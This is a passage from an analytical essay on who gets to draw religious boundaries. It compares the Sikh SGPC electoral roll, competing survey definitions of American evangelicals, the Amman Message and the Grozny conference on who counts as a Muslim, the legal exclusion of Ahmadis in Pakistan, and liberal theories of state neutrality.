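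A breakaway Akali faction complains that the delay lets one side keep control. In November 2026 the house elected Harjinder Singh Dhami, again the Akali Dal leader's choice, president for a sixth consecutive term, according to Hindustan Times' *Dhami re-elected SGPC president for 6th consecutive term*. At the same session, the house demanded general elections every five years, so the SGPC does not openly defend the delay.

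### The regress

Suppose the government let Sikhs vote on whether Sehajdharis belong on the roll. Officials would need a roll for that vote and could choose from several already used under the law.

| Electorate | Where the law has used it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who makes the declaration | SGPC voters before 1944 | Sehajdharis may vote |
| Keshdharis and Sehajdharis who meet the 1959 definition | SGPC voters before the 2003 notification | Sehajdharis probably may vote |
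| Keshdharis only | SGPC voters under the 2016 amendment | Sehajdharis probably may not vote |
| Amritdharis only | SGPC candidates since 1944 | Sehajdharis almost certainly may not vote |

If there really were 7 million eligible Sehajdharis, they would outnumber the 5.7 million people on the 2011 roll and could pass a proposal by themselves. If there were half as many, they would need support from about one in five people on that roll. If only Keshdharis could vote, the same proposal would need support from more than half of them.

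The political theorist Frederick Whelan set out the general problem in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983). Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so it presupposes that the group already exists. Before people can vote on who belongs, someone must determine who may take part in that vote. Holding another vote to settle that question raises the same problem again.

The electoral roll does not guarantee the result. Sehajdharis could vote until 2003, so the SGPC that asked for their exclusion between 2000 and 2002 had been chosen in elections open to them. But they could choose only among candidates who met the stricter test, and they were electing managers rather than voting on the boundary. The result of a referendum on the boundary would depend more on who was on the roll. Even if that result were hard to predict, the logical problem would remain, because the losers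 could still say that the wrong people had voted.

### Choosing the first electorate

One proposal would give a vote to everyone a decision affects. This rule favours Sehajdharis, who worship in the gurdwaras and donate money that the SGPC decides how to spend. It would also extend the vote further than they ask. The Federation itself describes Sehajdharis as people who follow no religion except Sikhism, but the Golden Temple receives visitors of every religion, and groups such as the Udasis and Nirmalas revere the Sikh scripture although Sikh reformers excluded them in the late nineteenth century. Giving all these people a vote could return gurdwaras to non-Sikh control, which the Act was meant to end.

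As Whelan pointed out, someone would also have to decide before each vote who is affected by it. An Amritdhari might say that he is seriously harmed if people who disregard the discipline control his holiest shrine, and that a casual worshipper loses little by not voting. A Sehajdhari might reply that losing the vote takes away his standing as a Sikh. An official comparing these harms would need a view of what a gurdwara is for and how much uncut hair matters to being a Sikh.

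Officials could instead start with the people every faction recognises. The SGPC and the Federation both accept Amritdharis as Sikhs, and the Federation's petition calls an Amritdhari a "true and unrivaled" Sikh. As in the earlier nine-person example, a vote among undisputed members would probably favour the strict side. Some Amritdharis may want to include Sehajdharis, who kept their vote throughout the 27 years that the hardliner Gurcharan Singh Tohra led the SGPC, but choosing this electorate still gives the strict side a large advantage. An agreement among leaders, such as the Amman Message among Muslims, would require a similar choice about whose leaders count.

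A legislature can stop the regress because its own electorate does not depend on who is a Sikh. It is not designed to favour one Sikh faction, but in practice it favours whichever faction has influence over it. Punjab's legislature protected the Sehajdharis' vote in 1944, and India's Parliament removed it in 2016. The Akali Dal was a partner in the governing coalition in 2016, and Bittu suggested renaming the law the "Badal" Gurdwara Act, after the family that led the party. The home minister, Rajnath Singh, told the lower house that SGPC members and office-bearers had asked for the change, according to Business Standard's *Par passes bill to bar Sahejdhari Sikhs from voting* (2016). The government therefore relied on a body that had been elected without Sehajdhari voters.

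The upper house also tried to leave the matter to Sikhs. According to India Legal, the presiding officer said the bill concerned Sikhs and that only they might wish to speak. The few Sikh members present, all from the Akali Dal, stayed silent, so the house passed the bill by voice vote without debate.

Parliament had already defined a Sikh more strictly in a 1971 law for the gurdwaras of Delhi. That definition requires uncut hair, and the declaration begins "I solemnly affirm that I am a Keshadhari Sikh" (India Code, 1971). The Delhi law therefore does not recognize a Sehajdhari who trims his beard as a Sikh, while the Punjab law can recognize him as one but deny him a vote.

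## How many Americans are evangelicals

Sikh factions can dispute an electoral roll because someone has to decide who may vote before the election. A pollster counting the members of a religion also has to decide which answers make someone a member. Her count can still look like a fair way to weigh a tradition's factions, because she asks a random sample of all adults the same questions without first ruling anyone out as an impostor.

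In 1998 Gallup's figures suggested that 47% of Americans were evangelical Christians. A study published that year by the sociologist Christian Smith and his colleagues put the share at 7%. The demographer Conrad Hackett gives both figures in The Immanent Frame's *The evangelical vote in question* (2008). He explains that Smith's team counted only churchgoing Protestants who chose "evangelical" from a list of Protestant identities, while Gallup counted everyone who said yes to a single question.

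The historian David Bebbington describes evangelicals by four emphases: the authority of the Bible, Jesus's death on the cross, the need for conversion, and active effort to spread the gospel. No authority decides who counts as an evangelical. The founders of the modern American movement liked the word because it was familiar but still unclaimed, according to Christianity Today's *Who Are Evangelicals?* (2025). The evangelist Billy Graham used it for his supporters, including Baptists, Lutherans, Pentecostals and members of Black churches.

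### Label, denomination or belief

The most common survey question is "Would you describe yourself as a born-again or evangelical Christian?" Gallup's *The Thorny Challenge of Defining Evangelicals* explains that the company adopted it in 1986, mainly to track a bloc of voters before the 1988 presidential election. The question combines two labels that many people don't treat as equivalent. When Gallup later asked about them separately, 27% of adults called themselves born again and 12% evangelical.

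Pew instead starts with the denomination a Protestant names. According to *Appendix B* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025), it counts Southern Baptists as evangelical, members of the American Baptist Churches USA as mainline (a group of generally more liberal denominations), and members of the National Baptist Convention, USA, as historically Black Protestants. But 35% of the people in the evangelical group gave a vague answer, such as "just a Baptist", and Pew placed them by their race, their answer to the born-again question, or both. Someone who answers "just a Baptist" and says he is born again counts as a historically Black Protestant if he is Black and as an evangelical otherwise. Pew puts people who call themselves "ex-vangelical" in the mainline group.

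Other researchers identify evangelicals by their beliefs. The polling firm Barna set out nine criteria in *Survey Explores Who Qualifies As an Evangelical* (2007), which apply regardless of respondents' church or what they call themselves. Respondents must have made a personal commitment to Jesus that still matters to them, and expect to reach heaven because they have confessed their sins and accepted him as their saviour. They must say their faith is very important to them and that they have a duty to share it. They must also believe that Satan exists, that salvation comes through grace and not works, that Jesus never sinned, that the Bible is accurate in everything it teaches, and that an all-knowing, all-powerful God created the universe and still rules it.

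The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) adopted a shorter test in 2015, which it had developed with the Christian polling organisation Lifeway Research. As LifeWay Research's *Evangelical Beliefs Definition* (2015) sets out, a respondent must strongly agree with four statements:

- "The Bible is the highest authority for what I believe."
- Encouraging non-Christians to trust Jesus as their saviour is "very important for me personally."
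- Jesus's death was "the only sacrifice that could remove the penalty of my sin."
- Eternal salvation is a free gift from God that goes only to people who rely on Jesus alone.

About half of those surveyed strongly agreed with each statement, and 30% strongly agreed with all four. Between 13% and 21% agreed only "somewhat" with any given statement, which was not enough to pass the test. Of the 30%, 4 percentage points were people who had not named Christianity as their religious preference. Two years later, a survey using the same four statements put the figure at 15% (Christianity Today, 2017). Evangelical belief is unlikely to have halved in two years, so differences between the surveys probably explain much of the drop.

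### What changes with the definition

Hackett and D. Michael Lindsay found in *Measuring evangelicalism* (2008) that different measures often lead to conflicting claims about how many evangelicals there are and what they are like. Woodberry (2012), who cites their study among others, gives education as an example. Evangelicals look least educated when researchers select people who read the Bible literally, most educated when researchers go by self-description, and somewhere in between when researchers sort by denomination.

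The Cooperative Election Study, a large political survey, asks about both denomination and the combined label, so researchers can compare the two definitions on the same people. Soler's *When we talk about evangelicals, who are we actually talking about?* does this with data from 2008 to 2024. The table adds Pew's own survey and several other counts. One is a 2017 figure, reported by Christianity Today, from PRRI, a polling institute that counts white Protestants who call themselves evangelical or born again. Another is from George Barna's *New Research Reveals the Limitations of Evangelicalism in American Society*, which applies a theological test based on the NAE's description of evangelicals to a 2024 survey.

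| Definition | Source | Share of adults | Race | Churchgoing | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to "born-again" or evangelical | Soler | About a third | 69% white, 18% Black | 51% weekly | 26% voted Democratic for the House in 2024 |
| Denomination, in the same survey | Soler | Just under a quarter | 76% white, 9% Black | 50% weekly | 21% voted Democratic for the House in 2024 |
| Denomination, in Pew's 2023–24 survey | Christianity Today | 23% | 72% white | Half weekly | 24% Democratic or leaning that way |
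| White Protestants who accept either label, 2017 | PRRI | 17% | All white | – | – |
| The four NAE statements, 2017 | Lifeway | 15% | – | – | – |
| "Evangelical" asked by itself | Gallup | 12% | – | – | – |
| Theological test, 2024 | George Barna | 10% | 74% white | 35% usually attend an evangelical church | 61% for Trump and 8% for Biden in January 2024 |

In the first two rows, churchgoing is almost identical and voting differs by five points. Yet only 48% of the people who accept the label belong to the denominational group, and a quarter of the denominational group reject the label. So two groups can look alike on average even when many people belong to only one of them. This counts against the idea that every definition badly distorts the picture. However, the Black share is twice as large under self-description.

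Counting evangelicals by self-description also includes people who aren't Protestant. In Soler's data, only 68% of those who accept the label are Protestant, while 9% are Catholic and another 9% describe their religion as "nothing in particular". Hackett notes that Orthodox and Jewish respondents often say yes too. The label has spread among Catholics over three decades, according to Christianity Today's *More Non-Evangelicals Are Calling Themselves Born Again* (2020). Some of these people may have had only the words "born again" in mind. Others may consider themselves evangelical, and Soler mentions a movement called evangelical Catholicism. In The Immanent Frame's *The measurement of evangelicals*, the political scientist Corwin Smidt defines evangelical Protestantism as a tradition based on affiliation, so a Catholic cannot belong to it whatever she believes. A pollster who asks only Protestants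 whether they are evangelical assumes a similar definition.

The evidence on Black Christians is harder to interpret. Smidt expects belief tests to count many more of them as evangelical than other methods do, and so to raise the Democratic share of evangelicals. Lifeway's 2015 survey gives him some support, since only 25% of African Americans who passed its belief test called themselves evangelical, compared with 62% of whites. But the people who met Barna's nine-point definition in 2006 were whiter and less Democratic than those who called themselves evangelicals. The wording of the label may matter as much as the choice between labels and beliefs, because 45% of Black Americans say yes when asked whether they are "born-again" or evangelical.

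### What most evangelicals think

In its 2006 surveys, Barna found that 65% of the people who passed its nine-point test for evangelicals were mostly conservative on social and political matters, compared with 45% of the people who called themselves evangelicals. The gap is much too large to be explained by sampling error. A reporter could have used the same surveys to write that most evangelicals were conservative or that most were not, depending on the definition.

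The difference in the share of conservatives comes from self-described evangelicals who fail the nine-point test. Of every 100 people who use the label, 19 passed. If those 19 were as conservative as the nine-point group as a whole, about 12 of them were conservatives. Since 45 of the 100 were conservatives, the other 33 must have been among the 81 who failed, or about 40% of them. Counting only the 19 who passed would therefore raise the conservative share from 45% to more than 60%.

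The majority against legal abortion depends less on how evangelicals are defined. In April 2024, 73% of white evangelical Protestants said abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, according to a Pew poll reported by Baptist News Global. The figure was 65% in Pew's broader denominational group. A Pew Research Center table gives 28% for Black Protestants. Suppose a new definition combined white evangelical Protestants with Black Protestants who held evangelical beliefs. If 18% of that group were Black, as in Soler's self-described group, these rates imply that about 65% would still want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases. Black Protestants would have to make up just over half of the group to eliminate the majority, and those who passed a strict test of doctrine might well be more conservative than Black Protestants in general.

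A narrower majority could disappear more easily. Of the evangelicals in Pew's 2023–24 survey, 55% thought the growing immigrant population had made the country worse. If the people added by a broader definition made up a quarter of the new group, and 35% of those added agreed, the total would fall to 50% (0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 35 = 50).

### Whom each definition suits

Belief tests suit theologians and church leaders who think that doctrine makes someone an evangelical. Leith Anderson, the NAE's president when it adopted its test, complained in a Lifeway (2015) announcement that researchers had often misclassified evangelicals. Ed Stetzer, who then ran Lifeway Research, told Christianity Today (2015) that the test measured the beliefs that evangelicals, "as determined by the NAE", think best define their movement. A count based on this test therefore starts with a group already assumed to be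 evangelical, represented by one association. Belief tests also decide disputes between people who might all call themselves evangelicals. The NAE's test excludes anyone who suspects that God also saves people of other religions, and Barna's excludes anyone who doubts that Satan exists.

These tests make the movement look smaller, but a low count, like a high one, can be politically useful. George Barna thinks the smaller figure is right and accuses journalists of inflating the number of evangelicals. He also argues that some journalists portray evangelicals as a danger to democracy, and replies that their numbers are "significant but in no way dominant".

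A broad definition suits organisers who want a large constituency. Nancy French, co-founder of Evangelicals for Mitt, which supported Mitt Romney for president, told Baptist News Global that Barna's restrictive definition "skews the numbers". She defined evangelicals as people who believe in the Nicene Creed, which would include most Catholics and Orthodox Christians. French objected in particular to Barna's question about Satan, though Barna also has a four-point test that leaves it out.

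Counting people who call themselves evangelicals suits scholars such as the historian Matthew Avery Sutton, who has argued that evangelicalism is really political. According to the sociologist Robert Wuthnow, many Americans knew the term only from polls and thought of themselves as evangelicals only when asked during an election. If he is right, election pollsters helped create some of the evangelicals they counted.

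Counting by denomination suits people who think of a tradition as a set of institutions with a shared history. Pew Research Center's count includes people who never or almost never attend services, who make up nearly a quarter of its evangelicals. Pew's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* explains that Black churches are treated separately because slavery and segregation shaped them. Members who value that separate history may welcome the distinction. But the rule excludes, by design, a Black Baptist who gives a vague denomination and considers himself an evangelical, although his white neighbour can be counted with the same answers. Christianity Today's *The Mismeasure of Evangelicals* (1996) called the separation "particularly touchy", because the two groups' religious beliefs are very similar.

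### Whether a published definition is enough

A pollster could reply that her count is neutral if she publishes her definition and chooses one that fits her question. Soler similarly advises researchers to choose a definition that suits their goals. In an article by Smietana, Lifeway's McConnell says that self-identification misses churchgoers who dislike the label but helps show who feels they belong.

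Choosing the definition of "evangelical" that fits the question works in many cases. A campaign may want to know how people who answer yes to the born-again question will vote, and a mission agency may want to know how many adults accept its doctrine. Both could simply describe the answers people gave, without needing the word "evangelicals". But this approach fails when someone asks what evangelicals think about immigration, because the pollster must decide who the evangelicals are before choosing a definition that fits the question.

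The choice of definition can also depend on what researchers want to predict. Smidt favours affiliation partly because it predicts political attitudes well, and he faults belief tests for making evangelicals less politically distinctive. Soler judges each measure partly by whether it predicts conservative attitudes. This is sensible for forecasting an election, but researchers who choose a definition because it picks out conservatives cannot then cite the resulting group as independent evidence that evangelicals are conservative.

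Reports of survey results also tend to omit the published definitions, so a reader who sees only the headline cannot correct for them. Gallup's own analysts shortened "born again or evangelical" to "evangelicals" in 1986, and reporters still do. On the day of the 2008 presidential election, Hackett believed that news agencies were giving exit-poll results only for *white* evangelicals.

Woodberry recommends that surveys measure affiliation carefully and also ask about doctrine. Reporting several counts lets readers see that the majority against legal abortion remains when the definition changes, while Barna's conservative majority disappears. This is more informative than any single figure, but it doesn't help someone who needs one set of weights, for instance to give each Islamic school of law influence in proportion to its adherents.

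## The Amman Message and those it left out

Weighting the Islamic schools of law by number of followers, or testing an AI system on what they teach, first requires a list of the schools. Scholars who met in Jordan in July 2005 listed eight and declared that an adherent of any of them is a Muslim. The list rested on an agreement among leaders of rival factions to treat one another's followers as Muslims.

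Their main purpose was to restrain takfir, the declaration that someone who professes Islam is really an unbeliever. Takfir was dangerous because classical jurists treated apostasy as a capital crime that also dissolved a marriage. In 2005 militants in neighbouring Iraq were using it to justify killing Shi'is.

### Three questions from a king

On 9 November 2004 King Abdullah II of Jordan issued the Amman Message, a statement that presented Islam as a religion of moderation and condemned terrorism. According to the Royal Aal al-Bayt Institute for Islamic Thought's *The Amman Message* (2009), he then sought more religious authority for it by sending three questions to 24 senior scholars: who is a Muslim, whether it is permissible to declare someone an apostate, and who has the right to issue fatwas (legal rulings). Those who replied included the head of al-Azhar in Cairo, the most prestigious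 Sunni institution; Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani in Iraq, probably the most influential Shi'i jurist; the Grand Mufti of Oman; and the jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi.

The king next invited scholars to Amman for a conference on 4–6 July 2005. *Muslim clerics endorse religious edicts* (2005), on King Abdullah II's official website, gives their number as more than 170, and later publications give it as 200. The scholars signed a statement whose first three parts became known as the Three Points.

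The first point of the Amman Message's official text lists four Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), two Shi'i schools (Ja'fari and Zaydi), the Ibadi school (strongest in Oman) and the Thahiri school (literalist, with few followers today). It says that adherents of all eight are Muslims, that nobody may declare them apostates (takfir), and that their "blood, honour, and property are inviolable". It also forbids takfir against anyone who holds the Ash'ari creed (one of the main Sunni theologies), practises "real" Sufism or subscribes to "true Salafi thought". A general clause protects any other group of Muslims who believe in God, his Messenger and the pillars of faith, acknowledge the five pillars of Islam, and do not deny any "necessarily self-evident tenet of religion". The third point allows only people whom the schools consider qualified to issue fatwas, and forbids anyone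 to create a new school.

The words "real," applied to Sufism, and "true," applied to Salafi thought, probably made the text easier to sign, because they let each side concede less than the other may think. A Salafi who condemns prayer at saints' tombs can accept the clause on Sufism by deciding that real Sufis don't pray there, and a Sufi can accept the clause on Salafis by deciding that true Salafis leave the tombs alone.

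### Recognition as an exchange

An agreement like the Amman Message sets the boundary where all the invited parties can accept it, and each faction that joins gains recognition by recognizing the others. Shi'i authorities obtained a statement from leading Sunnis that Ja'faris are Muslims, and in return they affirmed that people who had often denied this were Muslims too.

More than one boundary can meet that condition. Suppose there are four factions. A and B recognise each other, as do A and C, but B and C do not. D recognises all the others, but none of them recognises D. A host who invites A and B can announce unanimous agreement, as can a host who invites A and C, and so can D's members if they meet alone. Kasher's procedure at least specified where to begin, and it admitted a newcomer whom only one insider recognised, whereas here any invited party can keep a newcomer out.

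Much depends on who was invited, and King Abdullah II issued the invitations. Two days before the scholars adopted the list of eight schools, he told them that representatives of the eight had gathered, and he named them all, in his speech *To the Opening Session of the International Islamic Conference*, which is on his official website. He may have taken the list from the rulings he had already received, but someone had also chosen the scholars who wrote those rulings. The Amman Message project's official introduction describes these scholars as representing "all the branches of Islam", which nobody can check without first knowing what the branches are.

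The organisers called the result a consensus of the whole Muslim community. The Royal Aal al-Bayt Institute argues that this makes it religiously binding, because the Prophet said his community would not agree on an error. Whether the community is unanimous depends on who belongs to it. If a group's objections do not count until others recognise the group as Muslim, excluding it can never break the consensus. The institute also describes the more than 500 endorsers as leading scholars, though its list includes the president of Yemen, a newspaper editor and a book distributor.

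Browers (2011), in *Official Islam and the Limits of Communicative Action*, doubts that the declaration was as good an example of agreement through open argument as it may seem. Its later history gives some reason for doubt, because the parties kept adjusting what they had agreed to. The Amman Message's *The Making of a Universal Religious and Political Islamic Consensus* reproduces two later versions:

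- In December 2005 a summit of Muslim governments in Mecca forbade takfir against followers of the schools "as long as" they hold the basic beliefs and deny no self-evident tenet. In Amman the scholars had attached this condition to other groups but not to adherents of the eight schools.
- In June 2006 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many countries, added that God has protected the Qur'an from any change. Some Sunnis accuse Shi'is of believing otherwise. The jurists also wrote that the schools disagree about "some fundamentals", whereas the scholars in Amman had confined their disagreements to secondary matters.

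The organisers call the 2006 version essentially identical to the first. But under the Mecca wording, a critic can accept that the Ja'fari school is Muslim and still declare a particular Ja'fari an apostate.

Taqi Usmani, a prominent Pakistani jurist who endorsed the declaration, had reasoned in roughly this way. The fatwa department of the seminary Madrassah Inaamiyyah, in an answer on IslamQA, denies that he accepted the whole text or that there was any consensus. It quotes a separate fatwa in which he considers takfir *necessary* against people who reject something everyone knows is part of the religion. His examples include Shi'is who think the Qur'an has been altered, Alawis who attribute divinity to a human being, and "Qadiyanis", a name for Ahmadis that they regard as an insult.

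### Entering through a named school

Ismailis are Shi'is who separated from the larger Twelver branch in the eighth century over who should succeed the imam Ja'far al-Sadiq. None of the eight schools is Ismaili. The organisers had nevertheless invited a message from the Ismailis' hereditary leader, the Aga Khan, according to the Institute of Ismaili Studies' *The International Islamic Conference Amman Jordan*. In his letter, published by the Institute of Ismaili Studies (2005), he wrote that his community had historically adhered to the Ja'fari school "and other Madhahib of close affinity", and still did so under the authority of the living Ismaili imam, whom Twelver Ja'faris do not accept. He also affirmed that Muhammad was the "last and final Prophet".

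The Ismailis therefore had a place under the Ja'fari school, a heading used mainly by other Shi'is. Their claim to it is reasonable, since the school is named after an imam whom both branches revere. But their case shows that a list of schools leaves part of the boundary open, because someone still has to decide who adheres to each school.

Ahmadis faced that difficulty too, but they were not invited. They follow Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, who founded their movement in Punjab in 1889 and whom most of them consider a prophet subordinate to Muhammad. EBSCO's *Ahmadiyya (religious movement)* explains that Ahmad claimed he brought no new law and therefore respected the belief that Muhammad was the Seal of the Prophets. Most other Muslims understand that title to rule out any later prophet.

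Ahmadis broadly follow the Hanafi school in legal matters, so an Ahmadi could claim protection as a Hanafi under the literal wording of the first point, much as an Ismaili can as a Ja'fari. Other Hanafis would reject the claim, and none of the authorities whose rulings the royal court cited in 2005 was Ahmadi.

An Ahmadi could also affirm every belief the scholars listed in their second point, which describes Muhammad as a prophet and messenger to all mankind but not as the last one. Only the clause about self-evident tenets could still exclude Ahmadis, and the scholars did not say what those tenets are. Usmani could therefore endorse the text believing that it excludes Ahmadis, while a more lenient scholar could endorse it hoping that it doesn't. If the drafters had settled the question in the Ahmadis' favour, they would probably have lost signatories whose followers far outnumber the Ahmadis.

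### The Ahmadis under Pakistani law

Pakistan's parliament had settled the question three decades earlier. In September 1974 it amended the constitution so that a person is not a Muslim in law if they doubt the absolute finality of Muhammad's prophethood, or recognise any later claimant as a prophet or even as a religious reformer. The word "reformer" extends the exclusion to a smaller Ahmadi branch, based in Lahore, that honours Ahmad without considering him a prophet. The drafters framed this as a founding-doctrine rule but worded it to exclude Ahmadis.

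After riots against Ahmadis in 1953, a court of inquiry asked leading clerics to define a Muslim, and its report found that no two of them agreed. Yet clerics from rival Sunni movements, joined by Shi'is, had campaigned together to have Ahmadis declared non-Muslims, which shows that factions can agree to exclude a group long before they agree on what makes someone a member.

The boundary applies "for the purposes of" law, but its effects go much further than those of a limited administrative category like the ones in the Israeli statutes. IANS's *Pakistan's relentless persecution of Ahmadis breaches fundamental internal human rights norms* (2026) cites Human Rights Watch as saying that Pakistan made it a crime in 1984 for Ahmadis to call themselves Muslims or their places of worship mosques. IANS's *Global silence emboldens Pakistan's relentless persecution of Ahmadis* reports that an Ahmadi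 who "poses" as a Muslim or preaches his faith can go to prison for up to three years. Election officials keep Ahmadi voters on a separate list. A Pakistani who wants a passport that records him as a Muslim must sign a declaration that Ahmad, the Ahmadis' prophet, was an impostor, whereas the Sikh declaration in Punjab asks voters only about their own beliefs.

In September 2026 Pakistan's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a provincial ban on Ahmad's collected writings, which fill 23 volumes. IANS's *Pak court's ruling on 'Rohani Khazayeen' brings new phase in suppression* reports that Punjab's government imposed the ban in 2014 on the advice of a board of clerics, who thought the books could create hostility among Muslims. The campaign group Voice of Pakistan Minority says in IANS's *Ahmadis face escalating violence in Pakistan amid climate of impunity* that the judges held religious freedom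 to be subject to law, public policy and morality. The group also reported that a 65-year-old Ahmadi was killed that month on his way to worship, and that gunmen wounded a father and son.

NDTV's *UN Human Rights Experts Ask Pakistan To End Violence On Ahmadiyya Community* reports that United Nations experts complained in the same month that attacks on Ahmadis take place with "tacit official complicity". Farooq Aftab, an Ahmadi academic cited by IANS, argues that the law also gives attackers a justification, because a mob at an Ahmadi mosque can claim to be enforcing a boundary the state has drawn. The amendment cannot be the original cause of the violence, because the riots of 1953 preceded it. But it may make the violence harder to stop, since police who protect Ahmadi worshippers are protecting people whose worship is partly illegal.

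The precedent also worried other minorities. From the mid-1980s the militant Sunni group Sipah-e-Sahaba demanded that Pakistan declare Shi'is non-Muslims too, including those who had supported excluding the Ahmadis. This demand helps to explain why a promise of mutual recognition was worth having.

### Who is a Sunni? The Grozny conference

In August 2016, eleven years after the Amman conference, about 200 Sunni scholars met in Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, under the patronage of its ruler, Ramzan Kadyrov. They asked who the Sunnis are, a narrower question than the one at Amman. Their closing statement identified Sunnis as Ash'aris and Maturidis in theology, followers of the four Sunni schools in law, and sober Sufis in spiritual practice. Most Salafis reject both theologies and distrust Sufism. Many readers therefore concluded that the scholars had expelled Salafis, including the Saudi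 religious establishment, from Sunni Islam.

Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars accused the participants of sowing division among Muslims, and Qaradawi also condemned the conference. Ahmed el-Tayeb, the head of al-Azhar, had spoken in Grozny, and some Saudi commentators called on their government to reconsider its support for Egypt. Al-Azhar then distanced itself from the closing statement, pointing out that el-Tayeb's own speech had counted the "people of hadith" as Sunnis, a category in which Salafis place themselves.

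Ali Gomaa, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt who had supplied one of the rulings for Amman, also attended in Grozny, as did the Yemeni preacher Habib Ali al-Jifri, who had endorsed the Amman Message. They had not strictly contradicted themselves, because the Amman text protects true Salafis from being called apostates, and a person can be a Muslim without being a Sunni. But Salafis consider themselves the most faithful Sunnis, so they saw the Grozny statement as a partial withdrawal of the Amman Message.

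In terms of the four factions, the hosts in Grozny had invited A but not C. They could agree on a narrower boundary because those who would have objected were absent. The protests amounted to the veto that Salafis would have used if they had been present.

### Peace between the recognised

Supporters of mutual recognition can point out that Muslims' own authorities ruled on doctrine in Amman. A Sunni or a Shi'i is more likely to respect their answer than one from a judge, pollster or foreign official. The agreement also removes a religious excuse for killing, at least for anyone who accepts those authorities. Reset DOC's *Islams* counts the Amman Message among the most important pluralistic documents in recent exchanges between Muslims and others.

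It is uncertain how many potential killers accept those authorities. Four months after the conference, al-Qaeda in Iraq bombed three hotels in Amman. In 2007 Prince Ghazi bin Muhammad, who chaired the committee behind the Message, acknowledged the French scholar Olivier Roy's view that sophisticated theology may not change the minds of people drawn to violence. He replied that a proper understanding of the Three Points might keep "99.99%" of Muslims from sliding into takfir and terrorism, but he offered no evidence for the figure. He made a more modest and plausible point that a preacher who calls Shi'is apostates now has to explain why al-Azhar and dozens of governments disagree with him.

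The case against the agreement is that it protects established factions. The authorities who sign it define the qualifications for issuing fatwas and forbid new schools. If jurists had enforced that ban in the year 750, most of the eight schools would never have existed. The agreement is designed to favour groups that organised early, whatever their size. Its list includes the Thahiris, who have almost no living adherents, but omits the Ahmadis, who number in the millions.

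Muslims who reject the Amman Message entirely can also treat its supporters as another faction. A polemic on Sahih Iman describes them as a new sect, the "Ammanis", and names King Abdullah as its founder.

The scholars in Amman did not declare Ahmadis unbelievers, and Pakistan had excluded Ahmadis 31 years before the meeting, so it would be unfair to blame the scholars for the Ahmadis' situation there. The organisers' plans for the Three Points posed a greater risk. According to the Royal Aal al-Bayt Institute, the king hoped for national and international legislation that would use them to define Islam. Such laws would turn an agreement among factions not to denounce one another into a state's test of who is a Muslim. Officials would then have to interpret the clause about self-evident tenets to judge any group the signatories had not mentioned.

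A host could instead admit every group that promises to recognise all the others. Ahmadis might well accept those terms. The present signatories would then have to recognise Ahmadis in return. Those who share Usmani's view would presumably leave, and the agreement would lose much of its power to restrain violence against Shi'is. Here, including more groups conflicts with binding the people most inclined to takfir.

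Protection from violence does not have to depend on membership. The king's original statement of 2004 treats an assault on any human life as an assault on the right to life of all human beings, and declares that Islam honours everyone regardless of religion. That principle forbids violence against an Ahmadi whether or not he is a Muslim. It does not entitle him to enter Mecca, because Saudi Arabia admits only Muslims to the city and its officials have to decide who counts as one.

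## Whether neutral reasons can make a boundary neutral

A judge or a city clerk can admit that her boundary leaves one faction worse off and still call it neutral if her reasons for it do not assume that any faction is right about the tradition. Liberal philosophers developed this reply for the broader problem of how a state should treat citizens with different conceptions of the good (ideas of what makes a life worth living). If the reply also works for boundaries, the factions' losses in Fort Worth, Punjab and London do not by themselves show that anyone took sides against them.

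### Why unequal effects may not matter

Almost every law helps some ways of life more than others. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality*, following an argument by the philosopher Will Kymlicka, gives basic liberties as an example. Dull and unpopular ways of life do worse where people are free to leave them than where the law forces people to stay. A fair distribution of resources likewise makes it harder for people with expensive tastes to live as they would like. Liberals accept both results and do not think the state owes the losers compensation. By the same reasoning, a sect has no valid complaint against a law that lets its members leave, even if the sect shrinks as a result.

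Communitarian and republican critics reply that the supposedly neutral state is biased towards individualists. Kymlicka distinguishes three versions of this criticism in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), the article that Patten draws on, and argues that each misinterprets liberal theory. He grants that the critics raise important questions about state, society and culture, which he thinks both sides had ignored.

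Liberals who give up on equal effects usually judge neutrality by reasons instead. Koppelman (2014), in *Ronald Dworkin, Religion, and Neutrality*, quotes the philosopher Charles Larmore's version, which forbids political decisions to rely on the "presumed intrinsic superiority" of any conception of the good life. *Liberal Neutrality*, an article about Larmore's book *Patterns of Moral Complexity*, explains that he rejects the assumption that people's private ideals should also serve as political ideals. So an official may privately believe that Orthodox rabbis are right about who is a Jew and still leave that belief out of her reasons for a political decision.

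According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Larmore and John Rawls also try to make the case for neutrality itself neutral, by defending it without relying on a general philosophy of life. In *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls looks for a shared basis in a society's public political culture, meaning its main institutions and the ways people have traditionally interpreted them. His later book *Political Liberalism* gives citizens' full religious and philosophical outlooks no essential role in public justification. But Patten notes that Rawls limits neutrality there to "constitutional essentials". Pakistan's constitutional definition of a Muslim is plausibly one of these, but a school's admissions policy or a pollster's questionnaire probably is not. Rawls's argument therefore covers only some of the boundaries that factions fight over.

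### Neutral reasons for a one-sided rule

Patten thinks a test of reasons is too easy to pass. Suppose legislators have no idea whether the majority's religion is true, but make it the official religion because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority with most citizens. Their reason is neutral, yet an established church is the standard example of a state taking sides. Patten mentions that the philosopher Joseph Raz made a related criticism in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

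A boundary can pass the test in the same way. The clerk in the example of the council seat might adopt the larger congregation's list of Muslims because the list already exists and costs nothing to use. She assumes nothing about which congregation is right. Her rule is therefore a counterexample to step 5 of the argument against neutral boundaries, the claim that the reasons for any rule rest on a contested view of membership. But the larger congregation now decides who is a Muslim, so the rule favours one faction by design even though its justification is neutral.

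Raz also doubts that states should always aim at neutrality. He thinks autonomous people need an adequate range of valuable options, and that a state may sometimes act to keep those options available. An official who agreed might let a small sect control its own boundary because the sect would otherwise dissolve and its distinctive way of life would disappear. Patten answers that large liberal societies normally offer enough options without such help. If the tradition is divided, the official would also have to judge which faction's version is worth saving, which is close to the question she hoped to avoid.

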